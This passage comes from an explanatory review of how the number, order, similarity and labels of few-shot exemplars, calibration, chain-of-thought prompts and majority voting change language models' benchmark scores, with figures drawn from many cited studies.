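| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2, detective novels | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

The results in the table give uneven support to Chung and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models benefit from more worked solutions. Qwen3-14B's gain in geometry came entirely between 64 and 128 exemplars, and its score on the detective novels fell. GPT-5.2 improved steadily on the novels but not at all in geometry. Better evidence comes from a repeat of the number theory test with new exemplars in five random orders. Qwen3-14B's average rose at every step, from 86.3% with 16 exemplars to 91.2%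 with 128, and the standard deviation between orders stayed below one point.

Models without built-in reasoning did not improve reliably. Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy in mathematics as the number of exemplars grew, and Qwen2.5-14B went from 58.4% with 16 geometry exemplars to 57.4% with 90. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.6% to 32.8% over the same range, but its results with 90 exemplars were unstable, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points across different exemplar orders.

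To test whether the models used the reasoning in the exemplars, Chung and colleagues kept the geometry questions and answers but gave every exemplar the first one's solution. This made little difference with 16 exemplars. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 67.0% to 65.8%. They treat these drops as direct evidence that the models learn procedures from the exemplars, but the drops are small for a test of 479 questions. Going from 16 to 128 exemplars still raised Qwen3-8B's score by 8.1 points with the copied solution, compared with 9.4 points with the proper ones. Much of the improvement must have come from something other than solutions that matched the questions, perhaps the extra questions and answers.

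The choice and order of exemplars also affected reasoning tasks differently from classification tasks. Exemplars most similar to the question worked better than the least similar ones for banking enquiries, but worse for mathematics and detective novels, because questions with similar wording may need different methods. In one case, an exemplar retrieved for a question about a right-angled triangle relied on angles of 30 and 60 degrees, which did not help with that triangle. As the number of exemplars grew, their order mattered less in classification but tended to matter more in reasoning.

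Chung and colleagues then ordered the exemplars so that the subject matter changed gradually from one to the next. This raised GPT-5.2's geometry score with 64 exemplars from 75.4% to 80.8%. In the original order, changing the number of exemplars had changed its score by at most 1.3 points across the four numbers tested, so the order mattered more than the number for this model and task.

### Advice against exemplars for reasoning models

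Some developers recommend leaving out exemplars. According to Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) in *From Harm to Help*, the Chinese company DeepSeek warned in its report on the reasoning model R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that the usual few-shot prompts might lower the model's scores, and it evaluated R1 without them. They add that OpenAI tells users of its o-series reasoning models to avoid chain-of-thought prompts. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) repeats the advice for R1, citing lower performance on complex tasks.

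Wang, Liang and colleagues thought the exemplars in ordinary benchmark prompts might be too poor for reasoning models. They therefore gave five such models long, high-quality solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, choosing the solved problems most relevant to each question. Accuracy still fell for every model. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, it fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one exemplar and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA Diamond, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one exemplar and by 4 to 8 with three.

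The models tended to treat similar problems as identical and copied steps that did not apply. Accuracy improved when the researchers let a model reason with the exemplar in view but removed it before the model answered, although it remained below the zero-shot level. A better procedure had the model compare the two problems, note which methods carried over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the old solution. With this procedure, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 12 points higher on AIME than it did zero-shot. The worked solutions contained useful information, but the models used it poorly when it was simply placed in the prompt.

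*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) varies the number of worked solutions given to recent strong models and finds that zero-shot prompts work best in most settings, with a few narrow exceptions. OpenAI's o1-preview also became less accurate on medical questions when given five exemplars.

But DeepSeek's advice does not hold for every task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.8% with no exemplars to 91.3% with 30. The boundaries between levels are partly a matter of convention, which the model can learn from exemplars but not from further reasoning about a review.

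### Why the results for reasoning models conflict

A reasoning model can lose accuracy when given one worked solution and gain it when given a hundred, which is puzzling. The results of Chung and colleagues and those of Wang, Liang and colleagues do not strictly contradict each other, because Chung and colleagues report no zero-shot scores. Qwen3-14B did better in geometry with 128 exemplars than with 16, but it might have done better still with none. A few exemplars could lower accuracy and a larger number could then restore it. Xie and colleagues saw this pattern in their small artificial models, as did Brown and colleagues with GPT-3 on LAMBADA.

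Both teams tested Qwen3-8B, so a difference between models cannot be the whole explanation. The tasks and exemplars also differed. AIME is harder than most of MATH. Wang, Liang and colleagues used long solutions to similar problems, while Chung and colleagues used the shorter solutions supplied with the dataset and did not match them to each question. When Chung and colleagues did select similar problems, mathematics scores fell. Selecting similar problems therefore probably caused some of the losses on AIME.

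An experiment to settle the matter would test the same reasoning models on the same questions with 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128 exemplars. It would compare exemplars with short and long solutions, and problems chosen at random with problems similar to the test question, using several sets and orders for each number. Filler text of the same length would show how much of any change came from the length of the prompt. If only the similar problems lowered scores, copying would be the main cause, and evaluators could avoid the loss by choosing exemplars at random. If all kinds of exemplar lowered scores at first, and adding more brought them back no higher than the zero-shot level, DeepSeek's advice would be right for mathematics at any number of exemplars. If scores were clearly higher with 128 exemplars than with none, the advice would apply only to short prompts.

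## Experiments that vary which exemplars are used and in what order

An evaluator who runs a five-shot test has to choose five exemplars and their order. In 2021, researchers found that these choices could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. Newer models are less sensitive to them, but the effect is still large enough to matter when two scores are close.

### The order of the exemplars

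Four exemplars can go in 24 orders. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, asking base models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

An order that suited one model often did not suit another. One order scored 88.7% on the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% on the one with 0.8 billion. The rank correlation between the results for GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters was only 0.05, where 1 would mean an identical ranking of the orders. Giving two models the same prompt therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison, since the order may favour one of them.

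The largest GPT-3's scores on film reviews varied much less across prompts than those of the 2.7-billion-parameter version, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points compared with 10.7. But the larger model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points on classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice and order of exemplars affect scores on 14 open-weight models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. For each dataset they drew ten sets of exemplars, put each set in ten orders, and scored all 100 prompts on the same 500 questions. The average standard deviation of the scores was 2.0 points when only the order changed and 2.3 points when only the exemplars changed. On GSM8K the choice of exemplars mattered more (2.2 points, against 1.4 for order), while for GPT-5 nano order mattered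 slightly more (2.3 against 2.0).

If scores across random exemplar orders are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of two points, the best and worst of ten orders will differ by about six points on average. A developer who tries ten orders and reports the best will gain about three points over the average order. The usual confidence interval does not account for this gain.

Li, Wang and colleagues also searched for good orders by trying up to 128 of them on a separate set of labelled questions and keeping the one that scored highest. About 250 questions were enough to find an order close to the best available. But the best order for GSM8K did no better on MATH than an average random order, and vice versa, so evaluators would have to repeat the search for every benchmark.

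### Favoured labels and contextual calibration

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) investigated why order matters so much. They also used film reviews, and with one set of four exemplars, the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order. The model tended to give certain answers regardless of the question.

One such preference is for labels that appear often in the prompt. When the prompt had only one exemplar, the model tended to repeat that exemplar's label. On DBPedia, which has 14 topics, this lowered average accuracy from 36.0% with no exemplars to 25.9% with one. This preference is another reason to distrust results from prompts that leave out some classes, as Dwivedi and Soni's shorter prompts did.

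GPT-3 also tended to predict labels that appeared near the end of the prompt. When shown three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. This recency bias explains much of the effect of order. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions, found the same bias in newer models that read images as well as text.

Some of GPT-3's bias appears even without exemplars. With a zero-shot prompt on DBPedia, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", though the two topics were equally common in the test. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how often the words occur in ordinary text.

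Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias and then removes it. The evaluator keeps the exemplars but replaces the test question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. An unbiased model should then give every label the same probability. The evaluator divides each label's probability for a real question by its probability for the empty input, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

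q(label) = [ p(label | question) / p(label | empty input) ] / Σ [ p(label′ | question) / p(label′ | empty input) ]

The sum runs over all the labels. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 for the empty input, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. Without calibration, its answer is "positive". Dividing the review's probabilities by those for the empty input gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61. The calibrated answer is "negative" because the review made "positive" less likely than it was with the empty input.

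The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, for the largest GPT-3 with and without calibration.

| Task | No calibration, 0 exemplars | No calibration, 8 exemplars | Calibrated, 0 exemplars | Calibrated, 8 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 43.9 | 79.1 | 73.9 | 84.3 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 22.0 | 82.3 | 59.7 | 86.9 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 71.6 | 95.6 | 75.8 | 95.3 |
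| Question types (TREC) | 47.4 | 45.6 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Inference, three labels (CB) | 30.4 | 59.6 | 48.2 | 65.0 |
| Inference, two labels (RTE) | 57.8 | 66.2 | 57.8 | 65.5 |

Calibration helped most when there were no exemplars. On news topics, eight exemplars raised accuracy by 35 points without calibration but by only 10 points with it. On DBPedia, calibration reduced the gain from 60 points to 27. Much of the gain from exemplars on these two tasks therefore came from offsetting GPT-3's bias toward particular labels, which simple arithmetic could also do. On the question-type task, however, exemplars helped only after calibration.

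Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found that calibration raised accuracy considerably but left large differences between exemplar orders. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) reports that the method can fail on tasks with several sentences per input, where the empty input gives a poor estimate of the bias. A later version of the method replaces the empty input with random words from the task's texts. All these methods need the label probabilities, which many commercial services do not disclose, and they suit direct answers much better than answers that follow long written reasoning.

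### Exemplars similar to the question

An evaluator can choose new exemplars for each test question instead of using the same ones throughout. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, used a separate, smaller language model to turn every question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings got similar numbers. For each test question, they picked the training questions with the closest numbers as exemplars.

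In a trial with 100 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly when given the ten exemplars most similar to each question and 31% when given the ten least similar. On the full test, with 64 exemplars, using similar exemplars instead of random ones raised accuracy from 28.6% to 41.6%. The same change raised accuracy from 41.0% to 50.2% on WebQuestions and from 59.2% to 62.4% on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA result depended on the model used to measure similarity, and with one such model accuracy was lower than with random exemplars.

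Similar exemplars can help by supplying facts as well as showing what kind of answer is wanted. When asked which city had Zeus as its patron god, GPT-3 answered "Athens" with random exemplars, but correctly answered "Olympia" when the similar exemplars included a question about where the statue of Zeus at Olympia stood. Copying the answer to the most similar training question scored 24.0% on Natural Questions, so some test answers were already in the training set. A higher score with similar exemplars therefore partly reflects the search program and the training set, and is not directly comparable with a score from a fixed prompt.

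Order mattered little once the exemplars were similar to the question. Five orderings gave scores between 41.6% and 42.8% on Natural Questions. Microsoft's Medprompt later chose exemplars by similarity for medical questions, but in Chung and colleagues' many-shot tests, similar exemplars lowered mathematics scores.

### Whether the labels have to be correct

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether exemplars with wrong answers harm performance. They gave 16 exemplars with random labels to six language models with up to 175 billion parameters, using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They scored each model with both a direct method, which computes the probability of each label given the text, and a channel method, which computes the probability of the text given each label.

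Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes usually lowered scores more. Replacing the exemplar texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the settings tested, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the direct method. Min and colleagues concluded that exemplars help mainly by showing the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect. This fits the theory that exemplars identify a task the model has already learned.

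Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the averages hid large differences between tasks. They varied the percentage of correct labels, s, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × s

Across 17 classification datasets, β₁ was about 0.31, so going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points. On a hate speech dataset, β₁ was 0.815, which implies a drop of more than 80 points. It was close to zero on some other datasets, mostly ones where the models barely beat guessing even with correct labels. Including these datasets lowers the average effect, because wrong labels can't reduce accuracy much when it is already near chance.

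The two groups also used different methods. Yoo and colleagues relied mainly on the direct method and on accuracy, and they found that the channel method made models less sensitive to wrong labels. Random labels are a milder test than wrong ones because, with two classes, about half of them are correct by chance. Yoo and colleagues' line implies a loss of about 15 points when half the labels are correct, which is well above the average loss Min and colleagues found.

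The effect of exemplar labels also depends on model size. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was marked "negative" and vice versa. They still scored answers against the correct labels, so a model that followed the exemplars should score below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the most capable models available in 2022, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels reversed. GPT-3 base models fell only to about chance.

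*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) confirms that reversed labels usually harm performance significantly in LLaMA and Falcon models too. It compares correct and reversed labels over 100 runs, excluding cases where the model did no better than guessing to begin with.

Random labels follow no rule, so a model can fall back on what it already knows about positive and negative reviews. Reversed labels consistently contradict this knowledge, and a capable model can learn the reversed rule. Min and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that models can often do without correct labels, but not that they ignore labels.

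Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow reversed labels. The accuracy of PaLM, a base model from Google, fell as low as 31% when all labels were reversed, but that of its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. Yet Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest version. Flan-PaLM seems to have relied more on the labels' ordinary meanings, and learned from the exemplars when the labels had no relevant meaning.

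### Choosing exemplars on a validation set

Because exemplars and their order matter so much, an evaluator might try several prompts on some labelled questions and keep the best. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that the result is then no longer few-shot. An evaluator who uses 1,000 labelled questions to choose five exemplars has used 1,005 in total, so the fair comparison would be with a model fine-tuned on all 1,005. Brown and colleagues had used development data in this way for GPT-3, and Liu and colleagues' method searches a training set of 79,000 questions.

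Perez and colleagues measured the effect of this help. They collected about 12 prompt wordings for each of 41 types of factual question, such as where a person was born. Nine GPT models answered the questions with five exemplars in the prompt. The researchers then tried to choose the best wording using only those five exemplars. One method was cross-validation, in which they hid each exemplar's answer in turn, put the other four exemplars in the prompt, and checked what probability the model gave the hidden answer.

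The wordings chosen by cross-validation on five exemplars scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, which the researchers identified with held-out questions. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For most model sizes, the chosen wording beat the average one only about 56% of the time. Five exemplars are too few to show which prompt is best. The experiment varied the wording and averaged over all 120 orders of the exemplars, but the same objection applies to choosing exemplars or their order on a large validation set.

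Lu, Bartolo and colleagues proposed a way to choose an order without extra labelled data. They had the model write new texts in the style of the exemplars and then label those texts under each order. Bad orders tended to make the model give nearly every text the same label, so the researchers preferred orders that produced a balanced mix. They measured the balance by entropy:

H = −Σ p(label) × log p(label)

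Here p(label) is the share of the texts that received a given label. With two labels, H is zero if every text gets the same label and highest if the split is even. The method improved accuracy by a relative 13% on average across 11 tasks. On film reviews it raised the accuracy of the 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 74.5% to 84.8%, but it did not improve the largest GPT-3, which already scored 93.9%. The method would be a poor choice for a test in which one label is much more common than the others.

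The objection is serious when someone claims that a model learned a task from five examples, because the claim leaves out the labelled questions used to choose the prompt, which make up most of the data. It matters less when the aim is to find out what a model can do with a good prompt. In that case the evaluator should report how many labelled questions were used to choose the prompt, and use the same number to choose a prompt for each model. Reusing a prompt tuned for one model is not enough, because an exemplar order that works well for one model often doesn't work well for another.

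### Carefully chosen exemplars against none

Most of this research compares one set of exemplars with another. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues asked whether even well-chosen exemplars beat a zero-shot prompt that tells the model to reason step by step. They tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, LLaMA 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families on all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K and all 5,000 in MATH. The few-shot prompts included the same instruction, so the exemplars were the only difference.

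Exemplars initially seemed to help on GSM8K because of how two widely used evaluation programs, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, extracted answers. Models were prompted to put the final answer in a box, but the programs took the last number in the output. If a model boxed the right answer and then added a remark containing another number, the program marked it wrong. Models given exemplars usually avoided this by finishing in the expected style. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the boxed number, the zero-shot scores rose above all the few-shot scores.

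That first comparison was uneven, because they corrected the marking only for the zero-shot condition. They did, however, use the corrected program throughout their main experiment, which compared seven ways of choosing eight worked solutions:

- random choice
- the solutions most similar to the question
- the solutions with the most reasoning steps
- four more elaborate methods (Fast-Votek, DPP, MMR and EXPLORA), which variously look for diverse or complementary sets or test whole sets against each other.

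In most cases, none of the few-shot prompts beat the zero-shot prompt. In some settings on GSM8K, few-shot prompts scored about 0.2 points higher, or roughly three questions, which is well within sampling error. On MATH, nearly all the few-shot prompts scored lower than the zero-shot prompt.

Cheng and colleagues narrowed the gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores by replacing the standard solutions with ones written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. The new solutions generally produced higher scores than the usual eight exemplars. Few-shot scores usually still didn't exceed zero-shot scores, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored higher on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max than it did zero-shot.

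To test what the exemplars contributed, the researchers replaced parts of them with "xxx", first the questions, then the solutions as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Under the original marking program, accuracy on GSM8K fell at each step, reaching the uncorrected zero-shot level once all three parts were replaced. In a later test, they replaced half the words in the exemplars, shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. Accuracy fell little in most settings, especially with the 72-billion-parameter model. Together, these results are good evidence that the exemplars served mainly to set the format of the answer.

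Cheng and colleagues go further and conclude that strong models ignore exemplars, but one of their own results counts against this. LLaMA 3.1 8B had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K with eight exemplars as with none, but many of the questions it got wrong were different. It missed 91 questions in both conditions, 92 only without exemplars and 91 only with them, so the exemplars changed the outcome on 183 questions. They also found that one Qwen model gave little attention to the exemplars while writing its answer, but attention weights are an unreliable guide to what influences an output.

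Even with corrected marking, exemplars clearly improved accuracy for the small LLaMA 3.2 1B and for two older models from 2023, LLaMA 2 7B and Qwen 7B. The zero-shot prompt was best for LLaMA 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Size alone therefore does not determine whether exemplars help, since the newer Qwen2.5 1.5B benefited less from them than the older 7B models did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have already seen a great deal of step-by-step reasoning in training. Their experiments cover only mathematics, where a model can work out the answer without being told the conventions of the task.

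### The length of the reasoning in exemplars

All the models in that study were instruction-tuned. Base models depend more on exemplars, and what the exemplars contain can change their scores considerably. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex gave several base models MATH-500 exemplars with shorter or longer versions of the reasoning. Longer reasoning generally raised the scores, though the gain varied by model. Exemplars with brief solutions probably lead a base model to stop reasoning too soon.

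The developers used five exemplars with extended reasoning for their published comparison on MATH-500. Their model scored 91.1%, and five others scored between 60.2% and 84.8%. Models respond differently to the length of the reasoning, so another set of exemplars could change the gaps between their scores. For their standard reasoning tests, the developers chose exemplars that worked well across several models, which makes it less likely that the prompt favoured their own model.

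Yandex's developers left exemplars out of the hardest tests, including the AIME competition problems, because worked solutions can limit how long a model reasons. Without exemplars, base models often made formatting errors and their results varied a lot, so the developers gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored 80.7% on MATH-500 with exemplars but still scored close to zero on the harder zero-shot tests. The two sets of problems were different, so comparing the scores does not directly measure the effect of exemplars. But Yandex's model and two others did well under the same zero-shot conditions, which suggests that the drop had as much to do with the missing exemplars as with the difficulty of the problems.

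## Experiments that ask the model to reason before answering

The worked solutions that Yandex put in its exemplars follow a method from January 2022. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models solved far more arithmetic problems when the exemplars included the reasoning as well as the answer. Within months, other researchers got much of the same gain by adding a single sentence to the prompt. Developers now train many models to reason without being instructed to, which has changed what such an instruction can add.

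### Exemplars with written reasoning

Wei and colleagues wrote out solutions to eight arithmetic word problems and used them as examples in the prompt. The comparison prompt had the same problems with only the answers, so both prompts were few-shot and differed only in the written reasoning. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K and on a set of one-step problems.

| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, CoT | One-step problems, direct | One-step problems, CoT |
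|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (instruction-tuned), 6.7 billion parameters | 4.0 | 2.4 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3 (instruction-tuned), 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | 90.9 | 88.8 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | 41.8 | 46.6 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | 87.9 | 85.6 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 |

Reasoning tripled the largest PaLM's score on GSM8K but did not improve its score on one-step problems, which was already 94%. The smallest models did slightly worse on GSM8K with reasoning. They tended to write fluent but illogical solutions, and often didn't reach an answer that the marking program could read. Wei and colleagues say reasoning starts to help at about 100 billion parameters, but in their results it also tripled the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's GSM8K score.

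Results on other tasks also fitted the theory that written steps help when each step depends on the last. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name. After exemplars with two-word names, the largest PaLM got 63% of four-word names right when it reasoned first, but failed when it answered directly. Reasoning also raised its accuracy from 49.0% to 65.3% on working out dates and from 80.5% to 95.4% on judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, two tasks that later became part of BIG-Bench Hard. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, PaLM gained less than two points from reasoning and the largest GPT-3 lost six.

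The order of the exemplars had little effect on arithmetic scores, although Lu, Bartolo and colleagues had found large effects in classification. Accuracy sometimes depended heavily on who wrote the reasoning. When three people each wrote reasoning for the same exemplars, the accuracy of LaMDA, another Google model, ranged from 14.3% to 17.6% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% for direct answers. But on a task that required tracking whether a coin was heads up after a series of flips, it ranged from 71.4% to 99.6%.

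### Controls for extra tokens and extra information

A model that writes out its reasoning produces more tokens, and exemplars with reasoning contain more information. Either could explain the gain without the model making any use of its own steps. Wei and colleagues tested both possibilities with altered exemplars. In one version, a row of dots took the place of the reasoning. In another, the reasoning came after the answer, so the exemplars contained the same information but the model had to answer before it could write any steps. These are LaMDA's accuracies, in per cent:

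| What the exemplars showed | GSM8K | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 77.5 | 99.6 |

Only reasoning before the answer helped. The dots are a somewhat weak control, because on arithmetic problems there were only as many dots as characters in the equation, which is usually much shorter than a full solution. LaMDA also had not been trained to use dots. Still, the result matches the theory's prediction and He and colleagues' more recent experiments with filler text.

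Another version of the prompt had the model write only an equation before its answer. This did not help on GSM8K, where LaMDA scored 5.4%, but it raised accuracy on a collection of easier arithmetic problems from 43.2% to 50.1%. Full reasoning raised accuracy on the easier problems to 57.9%. Much of the difficulty of GSM8K seems to have been in turning the question into an equation, and reasoning in sentences seems to have helped with both that step and the calculation.

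### One sentence in place of exemplars

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues dropped the exemplars and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." Once the model had written its reasoning, they added a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and took the first number that followed as its answer. They tested text-davinci-002, the largest instruction-tuned GPT-3, under all four basic conditions. The table gives its percentage accuracy on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems. The few-shot prompts had eight exemplars.

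| Condition | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Few-shot, direct | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Few-shot CoT | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Prompting the model to reason added about 60 points on MultiArith and more than 30 on GSM8K, with or without examples in the prompt. Adding examples raised scores by 14 to 16 points on MultiArith and 5 to 8 on GSM8K. So for this model, most of the gain that Wei and colleagues got from worked examples came from getting the model to write out steps, which a short instruction could also do.

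Kojima and colleagues also tried 15 other phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think about this logically" gave 74.5% and "Let's think" gave 57.5%. Phrases that did not encourage reasoning did not help. A remark about a good restaurant nearby gave 17.5%, "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%. But "Let's think step by step", the sentence used in the main experiment, scored highest of all 16 on the same benchmark, so its 61-point gain is larger than an evaluator should have expected from an arbitrary instruction to reason.

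The closing phrase could also make reasoning look much more useful than it was. On StrategyQA, a test of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the model's direct answers scored 12.7% with one closing phrase and 54.3% with another. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must often have failed to say yes or no after the first phrase. When it reasoned before answering, it scored 54.8% with the first phrase and 52.3% with the second. Reasoning therefore appears to add 42 points with the first phrase and subtract two with the second. On GSM8K, the gain was about the same with both phrases.

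On CommonsenseQA, asking the model to reason first lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. When the model could not narrow the options down to one, it often listed several, and the scoring program took the first as its answer. On arithmetic problems, it sometimes reached the correct answer but then continued with unnecessary steps and changed it.

### Majority voting

These experiments took a single solution to each problem, built from the most probable token at every step. A slip early in that solution can spoil the answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, instead sampled 40 solutions at random and kept the most common final answer:

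chosen answer = the a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the answer from the i-th solution, and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if that answer equals a and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model writes five solutions to the baker problem and arrives at 27, 9, 57, 27 and 37. It got 9 by stopping before it added the new rolls, 57 by adding the rolls sold instead of subtracting them, and 37 through an arithmetic slip. Three of the five answers are wrong, but 27 wins with two votes because the mistakes led to different numbers.

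Voting can also lower a score, because it selects the answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a question has only two plausible answers and the vote is among 40 solutions. If each solution has a 60% chance of being right, the vote is right about 90% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the vote is right only about 10% of the time.

Self-consistency, which samples several reasoned solutions and takes the most common final answer, helped far more than it hurt on the benchmarks tested. With eight worked exemplars, it raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain on CommonsenseQA was smaller, from 79.0% to 80.7%. Accuracy was still rising at 40 solutions per question, but Wang and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten, which bring most of the benefit.

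PaLM thus scores 18 points higher on GSM8K when it has 40 attempts instead of one. If one developer reports a score with voting and another reports a score from single answers, that difference in method could account for the entire gap between their models. Writing 40 solutions also takes roughly 40 times as much computation as writing one. A fair comparison would give both models the same number of attempts, or a similar total number of tokens if one writes much longer solutions.

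Wang and colleagues compared two ways of voting over 40 LaMDA solutions to each GSM8K problem. Taking one solution under each of 40 exemplar orders gave 19.2%, while taking 40 random samples under one order gave 27.7%. A single solution without voting gave 17.1%. The improvement therefore depended on how much the solutions differed as well as on the number of attempts.

Another of their comparisons is less fair to the direct prompt. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reasoning lowered PaLM's accuracy from 84.8% to 79.1%, and voting then raised it to 86.3%. They present voting as a remedy for tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy, but the direct prompt had only one attempt, and voting needed much more computation to beat it by 1.5 points.

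### A smaller gain in newer models

By 2025, instructions to reason had become standard advice, but the models had changed a good deal. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025), tested five ordinary models and three reasoning models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. One prompt told the model to answer directly, without explanation or thinking, and another said "Think step by step." Each model answered each question 25 times per condition, so the results show how consistent the answers were as well as how often they were right.

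Asking the ordinary models to reason before answering raised their average accuracy by between 4.4 points (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7 points. These gains are useful but much smaller than those on GSM8K in 2022. The benchmarks differ, so the decline cannot be attributed to the models alone.

Asking models to reason first often made their answers less consistent. Meincke and colleagues counted the questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 trials. This share rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o. It fell for the other three ordinary models, including by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model's average score can rise while this measure falls. For example, a model that gets one question right 25 times and another 5 times has an average of 60%. If reasoning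 changes these counts to 24 and 15, the average rises to 78%, but the model no longer answers either question correctly every time. Someone who needs dependable answers to easy questions may therefore prefer the prompt with the lower average.

The instruction to reason before answering changed the three reasoning models' scores little. It raised the average by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three points is about six questions. The reasoning models' responses took 20% to 80% longer, an increase of 10 to 20 seconds. The non-reasoning models' responses took 35% to 600% longer, an increase of 5 to 15 seconds.

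Meincke and colleagues also included a default condition, with no instruction about reasoning and no required answer format. Many of the ordinary models wrote out short reasoning anyway. The direct prompt had therefore stopped them from reasoning as they normally would, and the 13.5-point gain is due as much to that restriction as to the request for reasoning. A user who simply types in a question would probably gain less from adding "Think step by step".

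### Tasks on which reasoning lowers scores

Reasoning had lowered a few scores in the early experiments, but without much of a pattern. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used psychology research to look for one. They chose six tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words, and predicted that reasoning before answering would also lower models' scores on three of them.

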